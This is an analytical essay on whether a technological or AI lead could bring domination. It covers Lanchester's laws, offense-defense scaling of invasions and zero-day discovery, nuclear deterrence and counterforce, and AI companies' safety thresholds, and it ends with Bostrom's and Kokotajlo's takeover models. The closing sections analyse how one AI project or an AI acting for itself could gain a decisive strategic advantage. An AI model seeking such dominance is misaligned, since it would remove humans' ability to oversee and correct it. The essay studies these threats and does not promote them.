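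The best evidence for the square law comes from the battle of Iwo Jima in 1945. *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (Stymfal, 2022) fitted several models to the daily number of American troops in action. The square law achieved an R² of 0.994, where 1 would be a perfect fit. In the fitted model, each Japanese soldier was about five times as effective as each American one. Japan still lost because the Americans started with 54,000 troops against 21,500. That is 2.5 times as many, which becomes 6.3 when squared and so outweighs the fivefold difference in effectiveness. Reinforcements later increased the American advantage.

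However, other laws fitted almost as well. The linear law reached 0.90, and a "logarithmic law", in which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers, reached 0.94. Many formulas in between scored above 0.99. The daily records also covered only the American side, so the Japanese numbers had to come from the model. The Iwo Jima data are therefore consistent with the square law but do little to rule out the other laws.

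Other battles fit the square law much less well. *Putting the art before the force* (Pincombe, Pincombe and Pearce, 2010) cites an earlier analysis of the 1943 battle of Kursk in which the linear law had an R² of 0.62 and the square law only 0.29. The paper's own analysis suggests one reason. For most of the battle, the amount of small-arms ammunition the Germans fired each day was unrelated to how many German soldiers were in action, whereas Lanchester's equations assume that more soldiers do more shooting.

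*Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) concludes that neither law fits that campaign. Hartley and Helmbold (1995) found that a single square-law battle did not fit the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War. A series of three such battles did fit, but a model with constant casualties fit just as well. Lanchester meant the square law for air combat, but *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat* finds that it fails there too, because attackers and defenders do not benefit equally from concentrating their forces. The Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016) lists nine tests against data from land warfare, none of which established the square law.

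Part of the trouble may be which soldiers analysts count. In *How Important are Superior Numbers?*, Kirkpatrick (2021) found that in American Civil War battles, the ratio of losses was inversely proportional to the ratio of numbers effectively engaged. If one side got twice as many soldiers into action as the other, it suffered half the other's losses. The square law's equations imply this for equally effective soldiers, but the finding applies to the troops who actually fight, who may be far fewer than those a commander has available.

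MacKay also reports an analysis of many battles, in which the best-fitting formula raises numbers to a power of only 0.7. By that formula, a side outnumbered three to one would need little more than twice the quality. The quality advantage needed could therefore be ninefold, threefold or about twofold, depending on the kind of fighting, and nobody knows which figure would apply to armies of AI-controlled weapons.

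### When attack and defence both grow

In Tullock's formula and Lanchester's laws, nothing changes if both sides grow in proportion. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that this need not be true when one side attacks and the other defends. They start from a general contest success function:

E[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*)

*A* is what the attacker invests, *D* is what the defender invests, and E[*S*] is the attacker's expected success. Success might mean a probability of victory, an area of captured territory or a number of security holes. Investment might mean money or military units.

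Earlier scholars often described the balance between attack and defence as a fixed ratio. If an attacker needs $3 million to overcome a defence that cost $1 million, they would call the balance 3:1. This assumes that $6 million is just enough to overcome $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe drop the assumption and measure the balance in two ways:

- *Ratio-for-success* is *D* divided by the smallest *A* that gives the attacker a chosen level of success. A higher value means that attacking is easier.
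- *Success-from-a-ratio* is how well the attacker does when the ratio of the two investments is fixed, for example when both sides invest the same amount.

Either measure can change as *D* grows. If it rises, growth favours attack, and if it falls, growth favours defence.

Their first model is a ground invasion. The attacker can strike at any of *N* points along a front, and the defender doesn't know which it will choose. The defender does best to spread its force evenly, with *D*/*N* at each point. The attacker does best to concentrate its force at a few points, up to a maximum of *M* at each, since troops packed more tightly would get in each other's way. Defenders have the benefit of cover, so the attacker breaks through only where it has more than *B* times the defender's force. The amount that gets through at each fully attacked point is

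*M* − *B* × *D*/*N*

or nothing if this is negative.

The second model concerns *zero days*, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about but the software's developers and users do not. The software has *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them on average. Attackers and defenders search independently, so the expected number of zero days is

*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

as long as neither *A* nor *D* exceeds *N*. The attacker finds *A* flaws, and the fraction gives the proportion of them that the defender has missed.

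With the values that Garfinkel and Dafoe use in their graphs (ten points or ten flaws, a maximum concentration of 1 and a required ratio of 2), equal investments produce these results:

| Investment by each side | Force that breaks through | Zero days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides' resources grow equally, the growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later. While both have few resources, the defender leaves gaps, and the attacker can exploit more of them as it grows. Once the defender has enough resources, it leaves no gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern *OD-scaling*, for offensive-then-defensive scaling.

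Once the defender has covered everything, its absolute capability decides that contest, and the ratio of investments stops mattering. In the invasion model, an attacker with a hundred times the defender's force would still fail if the defender had 5 units, because the attacker can't fit more than one unit at any point. In the software model, the attacker can't find a zero day, however much it searches, if the defender has already found all ten flaws.

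A lead matters most when few flaws have been found. If the attacker invests 5 units in finding flaws and the defender invests 1, the attacker can expect 4.5 zero days. If the investments are reversed, the attacker can expect only 0.5. An AI developer that is briefly ahead at this stage could therefore do or prevent a lot of damage.

Two historical cases illustrate the invasion model. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap when it invaded in 1940. If both countries had spent twice as much, France might have been able to close the gap. In 1944 the Allies deceived Germany into spreading its forces over many possible landing sites, which helped the Allies break through in Normandy. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that much larger forces on both sides would have let Germany defend every plausible site more comfortably.

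### What the scaling result assumes

Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together produce OD-scaling. An attack must fail wherever the defender has full coverage. The defender must be able to reach full coverage everywhere if it invests enough. At some lower level of investment, the attacker must be able to find a gap. Finally, the attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point, and achieve something if it succeeds at any point.

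Missile attacks on a ship probably don't meet the second condition. Suppose each defensive missile has a 50% chance of destroying the incoming missile it aims at, and every missile that gets past the defence hits the ship. On average, 5 missiles hit if each side fires 10, and 50 hit if each side fires 100. Adding missiles equally to both sides keeps favouring the attacker, because defensive missiles would interfere with each other long before they formed a solid wall. Nuclear deterrence relies on a similar difficulty, since the threat of a few missiles getting through can be enough to deter an attack.

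Drone swarms are harder to classify. Defensive drones could hover around a target, coordinate closely and deal with several attackers in turn, so they might be able to fill the surrounding airspace in a way missiles cannot. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider it plausible, but far from certain, that very large swarms would eventually favour defence.

The two main models also simplify a great deal. In the invasion model, all points on the front are alike, no reinforcements arrive during the battle, and losses grow in proportion to the size of the opposing force. The software model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody introduces new flaws, and that returns to effort don't diminish. Garfinkel and Dafoe relaxed these assumptions and found that the basic mechanism held under reasonable changes.

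Some of the changes affect who benefits in the meantime. If both sides use similar AI tools, they may tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. In the extreme case, two sides making equal effort would find exactly the same flaws, and the attacker would never get a zero day. New flaws help the attacker. Defenders can reach full coverage only if they find flaws faster than programmers, or the AI systems that now write code, create them.

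The software model also counts only flaws that the defender doesn't know about. This is reasonable for studying zero days, but users are not safe from a known flaw until someone writes a fix and they install it. Suppose that defenders fix only 80% of the flaws they find. If both sides find all ten flaws, the attacker still has two to exploit, however much more the defender spends on searching. The first of the four conditions would then fail, because finding every flaw would not be enough to defend against every attack.

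### AI and software flaws in 2025–2026

In 2019, human testers still consistently found flaws that automated tools missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe, writing that year, thought the short-term effect of better tools was ambiguous but expected defenders to benefit in the long run if the tools became good enough. By late 2026, AI had made flaws much easier for both attackers and defenders to find.

Defenders have made considerable use of it. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Apple, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and a handful of other companies access to a model called Mythos so that they could search their own code. Smith (2026) reports in *AI Can Find Your Vulnerabilities. It Still Can't Own What Happens Next* that the project uncovered bugs that had survived in their software. In the software model, early access raises *D* before *A* can catch up. For the many projects outside such arrangements,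 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) has published a guide to finding and fixing flaws with AI.

Attackers need less skill than they used to. In *I’ve never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026) describes how he found a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin in six hours, using two free AI models and no coding experience. More than 40,000 websites used the plugin. Otto reported the flaw, which helped the defenders, but a criminal could have found it just as easily. His discovery also suggests that the plugin was far from full coverage, since a beginner could still find a serious flaw so quickly.

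The delay between finding a flaw and fixing it everywhere gives attackers another opportunity. Laurente-Ticong (2026) reports in *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* that Google discovered an AI tool designed to analyse security patches and generate exploits for the flaws they fix. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers against anyone who hasn't installed it yet. As defenders find flaws faster, there will be more patches for such tools to analyse, and security teams may struggle to keep up. In *AI floods security teams with findings*, Sprague (2026) argues that the advantage now depends on what happens after a flaw is found.

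The number of software bugs being found seems to be growing very fast. In *AI Vulnerability Finding* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier quoted an estimate that 3% of all critical software bugs ever recorded had been found in the previous month. The estimate came from a comment on social media, so the exact figure may be unreliable, but Schneier agreed that it was "a new world".

Working out which side has gained more would require knowing how many attacks the fixes prevented and how many the discoveries made possible. Even an exact count of flaws wouldn't show this, and the reports from 2026 don't include either number. Both sides have clearly become more capable. Defenders with early access to strong models and enough staff to fix the flaws they find have probably gained the most, while organisations that are slow to install patches may be worse off.

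WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* raises the question of whether the present surge will eventually make software safer. If OD-scaling holds, it should, but at different times for different software. A large company might remove nearly every flaw from its own products while still depending on a small plugin that nobody has checked, and an attacker would then get in through the plugin.

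## Capabilities that matter whatever rivals have

A defender who has found and fixed every flaw in its software is safe however hard an attacker searches. Some other capabilities have most of their effect once their owner reaches a certain level, and a bigger lead over rivals adds little. The most important of these *threshold capabilities* in world politics is *second-strike capability*, the ability to absorb an attack and still inflict unacceptable damage on the attacker. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider nuclear deterrence central to explaining why the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a total war. Whichever attacked first could expect the other to destroy it in return.

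Suppose state A will not attack state B if it expects ten or more nuclear weapons to land on its cities. B has 200 weapons, and A's best surprise attack would destroy 90% of them. That leaves 20, so A doesn't attack. It makes no difference whether A has 1,000 weapons or 10,000, unless the extra ones let it destroy more of B's.

If A's methods improve until it can destroy 96% of B's weapons, only 8 survive. B still needs ten to deter A, so it no longer can. Second-strike capability is therefore not purely absolute. Its value doesn't depend on who has more weapons, but a rival can take it away by getting better at finding, destroying or intercepting the other side's weapons.

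### Sufficiency and superiority

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) that once each side can destroy the other, it no longer matters which has the larger arsenal. A state needs enough weapons to retaliate, but having more does not make it safer. Preble and Ruiz restate this view, known as *sufficiency*, in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter* (2026), and add that a larger force can make its owner less safe. Rivals may take the larger force as a sign that its owner plans to attack, and respond by building more weapons.

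Preble and Ruiz also distinguish deterrence, which discourages an adversary from acting, from *compellence*, which forces an adversary to do something or to stop doing it. They accuse believers in superiority of assuming that weapons that deter well also compel well. Their argument covers only attacks on a state's homeland. A force that is sufficient for a state's own survival may not be enough to protect its allies, because an enemy may doubt that the United States would risk Boston to defend Berlin.

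Matthew Kroenig, the best-known opponent of this view, accepts that both sides may have secure second-strike forces but argues that superiority still helps in a crisis. *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (Kroenig 2013) starts from *brinkmanship*, in which neither side would deliberately start a nuclear war but each can let the risk of one rise until the other backs down. A state that would suffer less in a war can tolerate more risk, so it should win more often.

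A small calculation shows what the two camps disagree about. Suppose that winning a crisis is worth *V* to a state, a nuclear war would cost it *C*, and backing down is worth nothing. If the other side will give way unless war breaks out first, the state should stand firm as long as the risk of war is below

*V*/(*V* + *C*)

With *V* at 10 and *C* at 990, the state will accept a risk of up to 1%. If a superior arsenal could destroy enough enemy weapons to reduce *C* to 490, the state would accept 2%. But if superiority reduced *C* only to 980, the limit would rise to 1.01%, a difference no leader would notice. Jervis's position amounts to saying that this last case, with *C* at 980, is the realistic one. Even in the case that best suits Kroenig's argument, with *C* at 490, an inferior state that cared twice as much about the outcome would accept almost the same risk as its superior opponent.

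Charles Glaser, a scholar of nuclear strategy, reviewed Kroenig's later book for H-Diplo/ISSF and doubted that Kroenig had answered the older arguments. Kroenig's case depends partly on counting the cities each side would lose, but a government that expects to lose dozens may not be much bolder just because its opponent would lose more.

### Two studies of nuclear coercion

In January 2013, the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies that seemed to contradict each other. One was Kroenig's, and the other was *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* by Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013).

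| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 crises between nuclear states, divided into 52 "dyads" (pairs of opponents) | More than 200 threats demanding a change in the status quo |
| Comparison | States with more nuclear weapons than their opponent against states with fewer | States with nuclear weapons against states without |
| Measure of success | Winning the crisis | The target gives in to the threat |
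| Result | Superior states were more likely to win | Nuclear states succeeded 20% of the time, others more than 30% |

Kroenig's result held after he controlled for conventional military strength and for how states get into crises. *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter of his later book, reports that superior states are over ten times more likely than inferior ones to achieve their basic goals. Sechser and Fuhrmann, using their own controls, found that nuclear weapons gave no coercive advantage. They argue that the threats are weak because nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory and using them would bring an enormous backlash. They add that a state demanding something new has been living without it, so its survival rarely depends on getting it.

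The studies address different questions, and both answers could be right. Nuclear weapons might be nearly useless for extracting concessions from states in general but still help against another nuclear state. Kroenig also counts successful defence as a victory. Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that he counted the 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis as an American victory, although the United States was trying to protect Taiwan, not take anything from China.

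They also looked up how the original database had coded Kroenig's 20 crises and found that the superior side won only 10. They called this a coin flip and concluded that the superior side does about as well as the inferior one. Their own table doesn't support that conclusion, because eight of the other ten crises had no winner. The inferior side won only two, the Berlin Wall crisis of 1961 and the war in Angola in 1975. The superior side therefore won 10 of the 12 crises that had a winner, although the United States shared one of those victories (Suez) with the Soviet Union. A fair coin would come up heads at least 10 times in 12 tosses only about 2% of the time.

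However, the 52 dyads come from dividing up only a few crises, and those crises are not independent. The United States was a winner in seven of the ten, and it had many advantages besides its arsenal.

Kroenig (2013) attacked the other study's data on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. In the main published results, almost nothing predicted whether a threat would work, not even the balance of conventional forces. In some additional results, weaker states did better, which he thought so implausible that the data had to be faulty. Another post on the blog argued that the result about conventional forces was unsurprising, because bargaining theories predict it. A strong state may demand more, and so get its way no more often than a weak one. That reasoning also applies to nuclear weapons, so a low success rate doesn't show that they are useless.

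Downes and Glaser think, in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, that both sides of the debate neglect selection effects. A state that expects to lose a crisis can give way before the crisis starts. The crises that do occur therefore tend to be between states evenly matched in strength and commitment, so neither factor predicts the winner. If nuclear superiority works mainly by persuading others not to start a dispute, those successes will be missing from data on crises.

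Case studies haven't settled this either. Preble and Ruiz reviewed the records of four of Kroenig's crises, including Cuba in 1962 and the Yom Kippur War of 1973. They concluded that the leaders involved found superiority irrelevant at best and a source of dangerous pressure at worst. Yet governments have often behaved as if superiority mattered. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* cites research showing that nuclear states kept trying to cancel out their rivals' advantages and make rival forces easier to destroy. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that results differ because crises work in different ways, which makes findings sensitive to the cases and methods a researcher chooses.

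This disagreement matters less than it first appears to for a debate about dominance. Even if Kroenig is right, the superior side still failed to win half of the crises and never came close to ruling its opponent. Superiority over a state that can retaliate seems to offer, at most, better results in some disputes.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Its lead was infinite by the crude measure of bomb ratios. The Soviet Union also could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

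Stalin defied the United States even while it was the only country with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union refused the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Over the next two years Stalin tightened his hold on eastern Europe, and in 1948 he blockaded West Berlin. The United States responded by flying in food and coal. Stalin lifted the blockade the following spring, so American power may have limited what he would try.

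Part of the explanation is that America's absolute nuclear capability was small, despite its lead. According to figures declassified later, the United States had only 9 bombs in 1946 and about 50 in 1948. Each was much weaker than later weapons, and bombers would have had to carry them through Soviet defences. In May 1949 a committee of American officers under General Hubert Harmon concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would do terrible damage but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have advanced into western Europe.

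American leaders also did not want such a war. Pimpale recounts that several hawks, including senior officers, called for a "preventive war" while the Soviet Union could not yet strike back, but the idea never got beyond a strategy exercise. The opportunity lasted in some form into the mid-1950s, because the Soviet Union at first had few bombs and no good way to deliver them. Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, objected to the number of deaths: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets."

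This history shows that a huge lead in one technology need not result in domination, even when everyone knows the lead is temporary. The United States never seriously tried to dominate, so the history doesn't show that domination was impossible. A more ruthless government might have tried in 1950 or 1952, when the arsenal was much larger. There has been only one nuclear monopoly, so nobody can say how often a state in that position would hold back.

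An AI lead could differ from the American nuclear monopoly in who controls it and how easily it can be expanded. Participants in a discussion published by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) noted that states developed and tightly controlled nuclear technology, while private companies drive most AI research. A president would therefore not be the only person deciding how to use an AI lead. Scarce uranium and plutonium kept the early American arsenal small, but a developer can copy a finished AI model onto every suitable computer it has. Factories would still have to build any weapons the model designs.

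### Whether AI could remove a rival's ability to retaliate

An actor seeking to dominate today would have to deal with several nuclear states. As Pimpale argues in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, it would have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disable all their arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage. A *counterforce* strike is an attack on an enemy's weapons and military forces, not its cities.

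Retaliation requires leaders who are able and willing to order it, weapons that survive to carry it out, and damage that the attacker cares about. A state with a lead in AI would need to remove only one of these to prevent retaliation. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large enough lead could make this possible. AI-assisted research might help a state locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, which are hard to attack mainly because they are hard to find. It might also produce much better missile defences.

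Better first strikes and better missile defence would reinforce each other. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* doubts that missile defence alone could stop retaliation, since a state could deliver nuclear weapons by bomber or torpedo, or smuggle them in beforehand. But after a first strike, the defence has to stop only the surviving missiles. If a strike destroys 95% of B's 200 weapons and the defence stops 90% of the remaining ten, one weapon gets through on average.

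Pimpale mentions a third possibility, that more precise weapons could disarm an enemy while killing far fewer people, which might make an attack politically acceptable. Eisenhower's objection would then be much weaker, and the restraint that American leaders showed in the 1950s might not be a good guide to what their successors would do with such weapons.

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will provide neither a dependable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. Neutralising a rival's nuclear weapons is extremely complex, nobody can rehearse it against the real target, and the defender can respond in many ways, such as using decoys, moving weapons unpredictably and keeping command systems off outside networks. He concludes that even a state with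 massive economic and conventional military advantages from AGI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed peer.

An attacker needs very high reliability to destroy all of B's weapons. If it has a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, and the chances are independent, it has only a 13% chance of destroying them all. A 99.9% chance against each weapon raises that to 82%. In practice the chances would not be independent. A wrong assumption about where B keeps its submarines could leave dozens of weapons intact, and a failure in B's chain of command could prevent B from launching any weapons at all. The attacker would have to be confident about both before it started.

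Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, share most of Fearon's doubts. In 80,000 Hours' *AI Won't End Mutually Assured Destruction (Probably)*, an interview recorded in November 2025, they consider submarines, mobile missiles, missile defence and command systems, and expect deterrence to survive. They also put more weight on a leader's willingness to strike than on the balance of forces. A president would have to risk the country's cities on an AI system's prediction that the strike would work, with no way to test it beforehand. They acknowledge that very rapid AI progress could change their conclusion.

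Fearon's case depends heavily on the defender having time to respond. If AI improved over several years, rivals who stayed a few months behind could move their weapons, add decoys and use their own AI to look for weaknesses. A leader that did decades' worth of research in a few months might get past these measures, but it would still have to build and deploy the sensors and interceptors where others could see them. Deterrence therefore seems likely to survive a small lead, but whether it would survive a very large and sudden one, which has no historical precedent, is much less certain.

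Belief in such a capability could be dangerous even if nobody has it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, warns that a state might attack because it fears that a rival is about to become able to disarm it. The same reasoning might lead states to sabotage each other's AI projects. Horowitz (2026) adds that the less confident nuclear states are in their second-strike forces, the more likely they are to integrate AI in ways that could make a conflict escalate at machine speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect that AI could bring arms races and dangerously short response times without ending deterrence.

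The threat of retaliation also works only against opponents who care about what they would lose. Pimpale notes that terrorists who don't value their own lives or anyone else's have little reason to fear it. The same may be true of an AI system acting for itself, which would have no population to lose. A nuclear war might still badly harm it, since it would need electricity and working computers, but Cold War experience with human governments is weak evidence of how it would behave.

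### Destroying and dominating

North Korea could kill millions of people with its nuclear weapons, but it can't make South Korea obey. Likewise, an AI system might be able to cause a catastrophe long before it or its users were close to a decisive strategic advantage.

Among the dangers of AGI, Fearon worries less about war between great powers than about individuals and small groups gaining the means to make biological, chemical and radiological weapons, or to run subversion campaigns that undermine social cohesion. Such a group might rank last on any measure of relative power and still do enormous harm.

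When a capability spreads to more groups, the danger that one of them will rule people can fall while the danger that one will kill a great many rises. If ten groups rather than one can make a deadly pathogen, each has less power over the others. But if each group independently has a 1% chance of using it each year, the yearly chance that at least one does so is 1% with one group, nearly 10% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

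For this reason, it makes sense to judge the danger of catastrophe mainly by an absolute standard and the danger of domination mainly by a relative one. The level of capability that counts as catastrophic doesn't depend on which developer is ahead, but it can change over time because harm depends on the victims' defences. A pathogen that would have killed millions in 2020 might kill far fewer people if AI helps to produce a vaccine within days.

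### Thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

The leading AI companies have published safety frameworks that work largely by absolute standards. A company names a dangerous capability, tests its models for it, and promises stronger protections once a model has it. The thresholds used by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind don't depend on whether the company is ahead of another. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model's biological and chemical capability as "High" if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has used a similar threshold for people with basic technical training. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

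OpenAI's threshold compares the model's help with what a novice could do using the tools available in 2021, so rivals' releases don't change the baseline. If the comparison used the tools available at the time of the test, every rival's release would raise the baseline. A model could then be extremely helpful to a would-be poisoner and still stay below the threshold, because other models were nearly as helpful.

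The companies' commitments about what to do after a model crosses a threshold are less fixed. OpenAI's framework allows it to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy contained a similar exception, and Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its adoption of some protections might depend on whether others adopted them too.

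The argument for these exceptions is about marginal risk. Suppose one company's unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 10%, and a second company's model then raises it to 10.5%. The second company can say that its safeguards would prevent very little. But the first company could have made the same argument if the second had released first, so a rule that looks reasonable for each of them can leave both without safeguards. OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than the other developer limits this problem, but standards can still fall in small steps.

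Anthropic moved further towards a relative standard in February 2026. Version 3 of its policy separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under this version, Anthropic expects to delay its own development mainly when it is in the lead and the risk of catastrophe is significant. This makes some sense, because a pause by a company in third place might only leave development to less careful competitors. It also means that the same model could justify a pause in one year and not in another, depending on who else had one like it.

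These frameworks are better suited to catastrophe than to domination. Their thresholds most relevant to domination concern AI systems that do AI research. OpenAI rates a model "High" on self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The threshold is the same whether one company reaches it or five do. A company that reached it alone might be starting a lead that nobody could close. If four rivals reached it in the same month, the model would probably give the company no power over them, although the five together might be advancing faster than anyone could make safe.

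## Measuring a lead in time, ideas or capability

A company that crosses a dangerous threshold one month before its rivals may gain a great deal or almost nothing, depending on how much its AI improves in that month. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared the usual lag between projects with the speed of the *takeoff*, his term for the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. If a takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects could go through it together, with none far enough ahead to overpower the rest. At speeds in between, either could happen.

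Bostrom estimated typical lags from six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed. The second country was behind by about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. These lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

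All six technologies needed factories and test sites, so they may overstate how long an AI developer would need to catch up. Bostrom's best example of a lead in pure ideas is public-key encryption. British government cryptographers knew two of its most important ideas by the early 1970s. Academics discovered them independently in 1976 and 1978, and nobody outside the British government could have measured the lead while it lasted.

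A lag can also stay the same while the gap in capability widens. In another of Bostrom's examples, a takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months before its rival. After nine months a project reaches the *crossover*, when its AI begins to contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else does. The leader reaches superintelligence three months later, in month 12, when its rival is still three months short of the crossover. The rival would reach superintelligence in month 18, so it is never more than six months behind. Bostrom nevertheless thought the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage in month 12 and could permanently disable its competitors.

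### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo's 2019 essay for AI Impacts argued that even a gradual takeoff, with many projects sharing in the progress, could leave one of them able to take over the world. He assumed, as he had heard Christiano predict, that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of 30 years over everyone else would have been enough for world domination.
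2. Faster progress shortens the necessary lead in proportion, so a lead of between 0.3 and 3 years would be enough during the takeoff.
3. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology, and an AI project could plausibly have one.
4. The project could keep its lead for the few years that matter.

Kokotajlo put the chance that one project or one AI would gain this ability at 30% or more. He left open whether that project or AI would use it.

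His evidence for the 30-year figure was that weapons went out of date quickly. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He also borrowed the Elo rating system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. One reader objected that a German army sent back to 1910 would have run out of fuel, because the economy of the time could not have supplied enough. No state has been 30 years ahead of all its rivals since the Industrial Revolution, so the figure remains a guess.

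Kokotajlo argued that a project could keep its lead, since leaks and spying would not become 10 to 100 times faster just because research did. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. Britain's laws failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought that one AI project would leak much less than a whole economy.

The essay also contains an arithmetic slip. Kokotajlo wrote that if the leader's advantage narrowed to six months, it would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But at 10 to 100 times the speed, six months is like 5 to 50 years. By his 30-year standard, a six-month lead would be enough only if progress were at least 60 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution.

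### Ideas and years

Kokotajlo himself found a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (Kokotajlo, 2021), where DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage. He had confused a lead in ideas that the leader keeps secret with a lead in time. The follower's speed connects the two:

time lead = ideas the follower still lacks ÷ ideas the follower gains per year

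Suppose the leader has 100 ideas that the follower lacks, and the follower gains every idea that the rest of the field finds. The lead lasts ten years when the field finds 10 ideas a year, but only one year when it finds 100. To stay ten years ahead at the faster rate, the leader would need 1,000 secret ideas.

In Kokotajlo's toy model, each project can use all public ideas plus its own secret ones, and the more ideas it can use, the faster it discovers others. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the leader's lead in ideas grows while its lead in time stays the same. For example, if each project's stock of ideas doubles every year, a leader with 200 and a follower with 100 will have 1,600 and 800 after three years. The gap has grown from 100 ideas to 800, but the follower is still one year behind. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars that accelerate up a ramp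 onto a highway, one three seconds after the other. The distance between them increases, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first.

Most projects don't discover everything themselves. Kokotajlo therefore considers a leader that makes 10% of its new discoveries in-house and takes the other 90% from public research. In the car comparison, a strong wind now pushes both cars equally and provides 90% of the leading car's acceleration.

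Faster research can shorten a lead measured in time even as the lead in ideas grows. Suppose the leader starts 100 ideas ahead of a follower that gains 9.8 ideas a year, which is a lead of just over ten years. Research then becomes ten times as fast. Both projects now get 90 ideas a year from public research, and the leader finds 10 of its own while the follower finds 8. After five years the leader is 110 ideas ahead, but the follower now gains 98 ideas a year and would need only about 13 months to gain that many.

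Kokotajlo concluded that it would be very hard for a project responsible for only a small fraction of general progress to keep a three-year lead throughout a takeoff, almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

### Whether dominance depends on ideas or years

A commenter on the review asked whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and thought a model built this way would probably be better than his own. He suggested looking for evidence that the number of years needed for dominance had fallen in step with the rise in ideas per year.

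His original argument already implies something close to this. If dominance takes a 30-year lead when the field finds 10 ideas a year, and a three-year lead when it finds 100, it takes 300 ideas in both cases. The table applies this standard to a leader that starts three years ahead:

| | Before the speed-up | After it, if all ideas are secret | After it, if nearly all ideas are public |
|---|---|---|---|
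| Ideas the follower gains per year | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Lead needed for dominance | 300 ideas, or 30 years | 300 ideas, or 3 years | 300 ideas, or 3 years |
| Leader's actual lead | 30 ideas, or 3 years | 300 ideas, or 3 years | About 30 ideas, or 0.3 years |

When public research drives the speed-up, the lead that the leader needs and the lead that it has both shrink to a tenth as many years, so the leader is no closer to dominance. When secret research drives it, the leader stays three years ahead, and that becomes enough for dominance. On this model, the effect of faster progress depends mostly on how much of it the leader keeps to itself. Kokotajlo guessed that a company would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, but he gave no calculation for that figure.

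The size of a lead also depends on how quickly secrets get out. Another commenter pointed out that leaks and spying depend largely on people and institutions, which may not speed up as much as AI research does. If discoveries stay secret for a year on average, a leader that makes 10 a year will hold about 10 secret ideas, and one that makes 100 a year will hold about 100. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but was unsure whether it would outweigh the effect of public research. He thought dominance was "probably" more likely in an AI takeoff than in earlier accelerations.

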